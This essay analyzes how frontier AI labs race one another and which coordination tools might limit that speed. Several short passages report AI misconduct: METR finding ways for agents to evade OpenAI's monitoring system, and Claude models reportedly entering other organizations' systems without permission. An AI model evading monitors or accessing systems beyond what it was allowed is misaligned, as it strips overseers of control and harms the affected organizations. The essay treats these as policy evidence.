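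DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Altman called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." Altman had already said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so its release on January 31 isn't evidence of a reaction to R1. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers, the day after R1's release, but they must have arranged it earlier.

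Soon after R1, OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning, as DeepSeek did. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times* reports that Altman later said DeepSeek had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products. This is good evidence that OpenAI reacted to R1, but the only evidence here that it sped up is Altman's promise to bring releases forward, and the first release after that promise was on schedule.

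### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo in which he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. On December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which beat Gemini 3 Pro on several benchmarks.

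OpenAI was already developing GPT-5.2 before the code red, though. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building it for many months. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman wrote the memo. Simo said the code red helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing.

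The competition may still have affected when OpenAI considered the model good enough to release. aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* notes that some employees reportedly asked for more time before the release. If so, OpenAI could have finished most of the work before Gemini 3 and still released the model sooner than it otherwise would have.

The code red changed how OpenAI used its staff and computing power, but that does not necessarily mean OpenAI raced harder. It moved people to its most popular product from other projects, including work on autonomous agents, which some people consider more dangerous than a better chatbot. The shift could have either sped up or slowed frontier research.

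Altman may also have overestimated the threat. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared (Keegan, *Altman*). OpenAI had acted on that fear within the previous two weeks.

Altman had no regrets about this, saying it was good to be paranoid about competitors and that he expected to declare a code red once or twice a year for a long time. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg (2025), in *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, that the company had declared several before. A false alarm delays some of a lab's projects, while ignoring a real threat could lose it customers for years, so a lab that cares only about its own position should accept many false alarms. But each false alarm still leads the lab to increase its effort, and rivals who reason the same way should respond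 to that increase.

### Mythos

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos provides weaker evidence that developers react to rivals. OpenAI soon expanded a program that gives trusted cybersecurity experts access to its models, but it had been running the program since February, and helping defenders doesn't show that it sped up its research. Ding concludes that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

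OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the federal government had asked for the limited release and would approve customers one by one, so OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic.

Even if OpenAI did speed up because of Mythos, the safety warning might not have been the reason. The lab in Ding's model has to infer a rival's progress from the danger, but Anthropic published Mythos's benchmark results at the same time as the warning, so its rivals did not have to.

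### A proof that began with a rumor

OpenAI says its researchers heard a rumor on September 1, 2026, that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. They had been training a new model since August 28 and were impressed by its results, so they responded by having it work on every Millennium problem that was still open. On September 5, it proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time.

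Altman said that the rumor was about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumor concerned work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and it was partly wrong. OpenAI contacted the pair after finishing its proof, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They had instead solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity.

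This case passes the timing test better than the others. The effort began on the day of the rumor, and OpenAI names the rumor as a cause. It might have tried the problems soon anyway, since it had a new model to evaluate, but probably not that day. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI also followed a research direction it learned about from the pair's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before the pair published it.

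The response was large by the standards of mathematics, with about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the proof. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's computing commitments average up to nearly $14 million an hour, so at that price the whole effort would cost roughly what the company plans to spend on computing in an hour.

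A lab may therefore respond to a rumor within hours if it only has to redirect agents it already has. It might not bring forward an expensive training run on the same evidence. But as AI takes over more research, labs will be able to carry out more of their decisions by redirecting agents, and they will have less reason to check a rumor before acting on it.

The rumor also helped produce the sort of advance it described. Starting on September 5, Anthropic had a Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI to worry about, and it also knew that OpenAI had an internal model much better than GPT-6 Astra.

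### How well announced dates have held up

If labs react to rumors, they might also react when a rival announces a date for some future capability. Whether they should react depends on how often such dates prove right. The next table lists some prominent examples and what had happened by early December 2026.

| Forecast or target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Missed for software in general |
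| Altman, June 2025: AI will probably "figure out novel insights" | 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind: even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Not yet due |
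| Hassabis, 2025: even odds of AGI | 2030 | Not yet due |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his forecast about code would come true in three to six months. In October 2025 he said that it had come true within Anthropic. But in June 2026 the company said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code, so his October claim was at best true of some teams. AI's share of the code did rise, as he predicted, but his date was at least several months too early.

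Altman's forecast about novel insights has clearly come true, since the Navier–Stokes proof is one. But the forecast was so vague that a much smaller discovery would have satisfied it.

OpenAI's target for a research assistant is the most useful test because it specified a month and an identifiable kind of system. In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same date in the same livestream, and The Information reported that OpenAI expected to meet it. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling it a goal. Calling a result plausible, expecting it and making it a goal are different levels of commitment. Altman's statement would still have been true if OpenAI had missed the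 date, because a plausible result may not happen.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, the company reported that:

- AI agents in its research organization did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor by mid-August, up from less than one before June.
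- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.
- Agents were succeeding at more of the tasks that researchers gave them, though people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Human interns need help too, so the last figure doesn't count much against OpenAI. In July, its researcher Noam Brown had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. On a reasonable reading of its target, OpenAI probably did meet it. But a rival wants to know how much OpenAI's overall research has sped up. The first two figures measure how much researchers use agents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the overall speedup is probably smaller than they might suggest.

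Three forecasts are too few to show whether a lab's dates are reliable, and the forecasts that would matter most to a race can't be checked yet. Google DeepMind's leaders have mostly given odds for distant years, and these will be hard to judge even when those years arrive. If Legg gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and it doesn't arrive by then, his forecast was not necessarily wrong.

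A lab can also affect whether its own forecast comes true. OpenAI chose its target, directed its research toward it, and decided when it had succeeded. Altman called the two OpenAI dates in the table the "core thrust" of the company's research program. For a rival, the dates are therefore more like information about OpenAI's plans than predictions about AI, and they may be useful even if OpenAI misses them.

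### Dates, released models and computing purchases

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is on track to automate AI research by a certain date. If a lab on track would announce the date 90 percent of the time, and a lab not on track would announce it 60 percent of the time, an announcement should raise the estimate only to 60 percent. If the rival instead releases a model that 90 percent of labs on track could build, but only 10 percent of the others could, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

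The cases fit this reasoning. Google reacted to ChatGPT, and OpenAI reacted to R1 and Gemini 3, all of which customers could use. OpenAI also reacted to a rumor about something a rival had supposedly already done. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic or Google changed its plans because OpenAI set a target for September 2026.

This could be partly because reactions to dates are harder to see. A code red involves a company-wide memo, which tends to leak. A lab that took a rival's date seriously might just hire more people or order more chips, and it would have other reasons for doing both. Also, labs might react to Gemini 3 because it could take their customers, whatever it revealed about Google's progress. Altman's memo came as ChatGPT's traffic was falling.

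Expected dates probably matter more for decisions that take years to pay off. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but building too slowly was the greater risk. His example was a company that plans for superintelligence in five years and then finds it is possible in three. He was talking about when the technology would arrive, whoever built it, but a believable date from a rival could change a company's estimate of when that will be.

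Computing purchases are harder to fake than dates, although plans to buy are less binding than contracts. OpenAI discussed its two research targets alongside a $1.4 trillion computing plan (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Altman spread this over about eight years, or $175 billion a year. The commitments that OpenAI later described average at most $120 billion a year. The two figures may not cover the same things, but a rival that matched the first would have been responding to more spending than OpenAI had firmly promised.

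OpenAI announced the dates and the computing plan together, so it would be hard to tell which one a rival was reacting to. A better test would be a case where a lab announced an earlier date without buying more chips or releasing a better model. If its rivals then brought forward their own training runs or computing orders, they would probably be reacting to the date itself.

### The German atomic bomb

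The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had good reason to fear that Germany would get one first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In 1939, Germany stopped the sale of uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and in 1940 it captured a Norwegian plant that produced heavy water, a material useful for reactors. Like an AI lab's computing purchases, these were signs of what Germany could attempt, but they didn't show how far it had got.

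Germany's atomic bomb program had not got far. Early in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and by that summer the government had settled for a modest research program. The United States began the Manhattan Project that same year and raced for more than two years against Germany, which had largely dropped out.

Even if the Germans had wanted to correct this mistake, nobody in Washington would have believed an announcement in 1942 that they were not building a bomb. The American decision was not necessarily unreasonable, since even a small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs could justify an enormous effort. Altman's occasional false alarms might be worthwhile for OpenAI for a similar reason.

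In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of the year, but hardly anyone followed him. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered.

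By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb there. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The government had spent most of the money, and the scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. So fear of Germany explains the start of the race much better than its pace at the end.

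An AI lab that learned it had overestimated a rival would be in a similar position. It would still have customers to keep, chips to pay for and other rivals to worry about. The lab would probably slow down most if it discovered its mistake early, before it had signed contracts and built a business around going fast. OpenAI learned what Alpöge and Buckmaster had actually solved only after finishing its own proof.

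## Whether existing coordination tools can limit speed

Better information about rivals may not slow a lab down much, so labs that want to slow down together probably need a tool that also limits competitors who would rather not. The table compares the main candidates by whether they limit speed, whom they bind, whether outsiders can see if companies comply, and what a company loses if it doesn't.

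| Tool | Limits speed? | Binds | Visible compliance? | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival close to success | Would remove one competitor | OpenAI | Yes, but OpenAI judges when it applies | Criticism |
| Joint pause after a failed safety test (proposal) | Yes, once a model fails | Labs that join | Only with an auditor | Depends on the contract |
| Donating windfall profits (proposal) | Indirectly, by shrinking the prize | Companies that sign | Yes, in their accounts | A lawsuit |
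| Outside evaluators inside labs | No | Anthropic and OpenAI | Partly, in published reports | Criticism |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies | Partly | No penalty |
| Government access before release | Delays releases only | Companies that take part | No | No formal penalty |
| Export controls on a model | Stops its release | The company concerned | Yes | Fines or prison |
| Inspected limits on computing power (proposal) | Yes | Countries that sign | Mostly, at large sites | Depends on the treaty |

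No coordination tool now in use limits how fast a lab does capability research, and the tools that would do so directly are still proposals.

### What labs can promise

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would take one competitor out of the race and give the leader less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely it is to succeed. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that Nobel-level AI was less than two years away, and OpenAI kept competing.

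Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that labs pause together whenever a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as developing biological weapons. The lab that built the model would stop training and deploying it and any similar models, and stop publishing related research. It would notify other labs directly, publicly or through a shared auditor, and they would also pause work on similar models. The labs would resume once they had analyzed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

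Under this scheme, every lab can go as fast as it likes until a model fails. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Depending on how both terms are defined, these incidents could have triggered several industry-wide pauses or none.

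The scheme also gives the leading lab a reason to test badly, because that lab will usually be the first to build a model that fails. A lab six months behind may have nothing similar in training, so it can keep going and catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programs and outside investigators to catch labs that skip tests, but by default their scheme relies on goodwill. They cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this is easier to agree on before anyone has set a threshold.

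The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would shrink the prize instead. A company signs a contract to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In one illustrative version, it gives away 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with annual profits of $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion.

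That is too little to change the race much. Suppose a much stricter clause took half of the prize in Gan's baseline. The prize's share of the industry's value would fall from a half to a third, and the hurdle for a month's delay would fall from 8.3 to 5.8 percent. Labs would slow down, but the hurdle would still be 23 times as high as under a common rule. A clause about profits also doesn't cover strategic power, although a rival's victory may be less frightening if the rival has to share the proceeds.

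Limits on profit are also easy to abandon when a company needs money. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, and the earliest investors could make at most 100 times their investment. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring, after investors had made some of their funding conditional on a new structure.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In a September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

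Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds.

Evaluators can still get a lab to put more effort into safety, even though they have no power to compel it. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

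### Antitrust law and an agreement to slow down

Labs might break the law if they tried to turn these separate promises into a joint limit on speed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason," weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court might see a joint pause as such an agreement.

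Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI labs because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But a lab would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

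Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk differs a lot between them.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Labs agree to pause together | High | They limit supply jointly |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Medium | One lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
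| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary slowdown carries the least legal risk when one lab acts alone, but this is also its weakest form. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. Labs could do better by promising to notify each other, accepting inspections and punishing anyone who cheats. But as Felstead points out, these features would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

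In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need one to work on safety, but his reply doesn't help with a joint limit on speed, which no lab can adopt alone.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep out challengers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption, so the companies may have wanted more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.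 Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an exemption to a defense bill, according to Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

On September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that paid subscribers were harmed.

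The suit looks weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and several executives who praise the same essay may just agree with it. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, but METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has been speeding up. Public statements can still carry legal risk. In 2006, the FTC took action against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used an earnings call to propose terms for ending a price war. A signed limit on speed would almost certainly lead to several lawsuits, given that praise for an essay led to one within a week.

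Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies that agree to slow down for safety, but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC have a chance to provide it because they are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

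Federal antitrust guidance would help some kinds of cooperation much more than others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing and information sharing, which need not reduce what any lab sells. Guidance could make labs more comfortable with both. Labs seem to need it, since Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* observes that American labs are not cooperating even to stop foreign rivals from distilling their models, where their interests mostly coincide. A limit on speed would reduce what labs sell, at least for a while, and federal guidance can't stop customers or states from suing over it. To be protected from those suits, labs would need Congress to pass an exemption or, better, to impose the limit itself.

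### The White House Accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's name for all AI. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

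Each company promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it independently, and a board committee will oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

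The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they settled on.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
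| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the December deadlines by hiring people and publishing a plan. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies don't have to publish the audit results and face no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His task force has been sterner about incidents, telling labs to report them and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

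The Accord doesn't limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk only by improving safety effort. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Labs would race faster, because each month of delay would remove less danger. They would put 75 percent of their compute into capability research, taking the extra compute from serving customers. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent.

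The signatories wrote that turning their commitments into law may eventually make sense. This would add penalties, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

### Access before release and export controls

In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until July 1. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

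These tools affect when customers get a model, but a lab can keep working on the next one while it waits. The tools may even make a later agreement on speed harder to keep. Each extra month of government testing keeps a model hidden from rivals for another month, and Fudenberg and Koh found that longer lags make secret racing more tempting.

The withdrawal in June is still the strongest action any government has taken against a frontier lab. It had legal force, since willful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and everyone could see whether Anthropic complied. But it bound only Anthropic, which lost 19 days of sales of its best models while its rivals kept selling theirs. A lab that expects this treatment might hurry less, because a lead is worth less if the government may take the leading model off the market. The lab might also keep its best models for internal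 use, where they could speed up its research.

The government has therefore shown that it can stop a release, but not that it would treat every lab alike. As of early November, it was refusing to publish information about the access framework, according to The Information. A common rule works because each lab knows its rivals face the same limit, and labs can't know this about a framework they can't read.

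### What inspectors could learn from computing power

Governments that agreed to limit speed would need to check each other, and computing power is the easiest thing to check because large data centers are hard to hide. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could go further and find out what the chips were doing:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model that it is working on.
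2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that they match the declared runs.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock.

The sample can be small. If a developer secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, however many chips the developer owns. If it uses only 0.1 percent, the chance drops to 26 percent.

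Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. About 32,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in 90 days while drawing about 45 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the power of a one-gigawatt data center. Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. It no longer seems a safe dividing line, because Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations, as Kaplan disclosed in December.

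The hidden site would also need fewer chips as methods improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with about 5,400 of the same chips. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back progress less every year.

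A hidden site is more useful for copying the frontier than for advancing it, because a developer would struggle to hide enough chips for the experiments that use most of a lab's research compute. Inspectors would therefore do better to limit total research compute, as Gan's common rule does. But research is hard to tell from other work. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Fingerprints might show which model a chip was running, but not whether the developer would use the answers to train a better one. To find that out, inspectors would need the developer's records, and a government may not want foreigners reading them.

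### The positions of the United States and China

Neither government has proposed a limit on speed. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance," in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported.

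China has asked for more international governance than the United States has. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a plan covering subjects such as safety standards and shared infrastructure. It has also become more open about the danger of AI. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But China has not offered to slow its developers down or to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

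The United States and China do sign statements together. Both were among the 86 countries that endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Both also endorsed non-binding G20 principles that favor light regulation. Their most specific agreement dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is close to the bans on obviously dangerous uses that Amodei considers most feasible, and it slows neither country down.

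Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The comparison supports him on the politics, since bitter rivals did accept those caps, but it is less helpful on verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a speed limit they would have to measure a rate of progress that depends partly on ideas.

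The administration's claim that American labs can't pause because China won't is also partly circular, because American officials can't find out whether China would accept a limit with inspections unless they are willing to discuss one.

### Whether a weak mechanism helps or harms

A weak mechanism could be a first step toward a strong one. In 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises. That agreement limited no weapons. The next year, it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspectors to verify compliance. The first agreement may have made the second easier by showing that inspections were tolerable. But Mikhail Gorbachev wanted both, so he might have signed the treaty without the earlier agreement.

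A weak mechanism could also reassure people without protecting them. The chemical industry started a safety program called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In its early years, the program had no outside auditors or meaningful penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies did. Members may have joined partly to protect their reputations.

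AI companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The average for securing model weights against theft was 17 percent. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they said, but the public had no way to know.

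Gan's model can be used to compare the benefit of audits that work with the harm of audits that labs wrongly believe work. If audits make safety research 50 percent more productive, labs respond by racing harder, which cancels about a third of the benefit, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 59 percent. If the audits achieve nothing but labs believe they work, labs race just as hard as in the first case, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent. With these numbers, audits reduce risk on average if they have more than about a 22 percent chance of working.

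The model leaves out the effect on politicians, which may be larger. Congress might feel less need to pass a binding limit if the companies appear to have the problem under control. It is hard to say whether the Accord has had this effect, because Trump opposed new rules before he signed it.

The Accord improves on the early Responsible Care program by requiring outside auditors. METR's test of OpenAI suggests that outsiders can find problems a lab has missed and get it to fix them. But METR published its findings, so OpenAI's rivals and the public could see the problems. An auditor that reports only to the company's board might get the same problems fixed, but it would do little to convince rivals that they could safely slow down.

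## Why racing can speed up while safety commitments stand

Anthropic published the first safety policy for frontier AI, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. The labs have also sped up, which the policies allow because few of their promises limit speed.

### Promises about safeguards

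Most of the promises are conditional. If a model reaches a certain capability, the lab will have certain safeguards in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could do this, Anthropic promises to keep using classifiers that block dangerous requests and to guard against theft. It also promises that, once AI can automate research, it will log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs for problems. A lab that gets its safeguards ready in time can build the next model as fast as it likes.

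Faster progress also weakens any promise tied to the calendar. Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At the rate METR estimated in November, the length of the tasks models can complete would roughly triple between reports six months apart. If progress were half as fast, that length would grow by about 80 percent. Tying safety work to progress avoids this problem. For example, Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new tests whenever effective compute (which counts both computing power and better methods) grew fourfold.

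Anthropic acknowledged this gap in an October roadmap, where it wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In late November it adopted a small speed limit, a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). If a lab built a new model every three months, the wait would add at most two weeks to each cycle.

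### How safety gains turn into speed

A lab may also respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's model, extra safety work makes each month of delay less valuable, so racing labs speed up.

The next table shows what happens when every lab has to spend a given share of its compute on safety. Gan doesn't report the third column, but it follows from the model's equations.

| Safety share | Research share when labs race | Chance of catastrophe if research stayed at 50% | Chance when labs race | Chance under a common rule |
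|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would cut the risk by 29 points if labs kept their old speed. But labs respond by racing faster, which cancels about 8 points, or roughly a quarter of the reduction. Even without that response, the risk would still be 46 percent, because safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of what labs learn at the baseline needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Labs therefore learn only 1.6 times as fast with five times as much safety compute.

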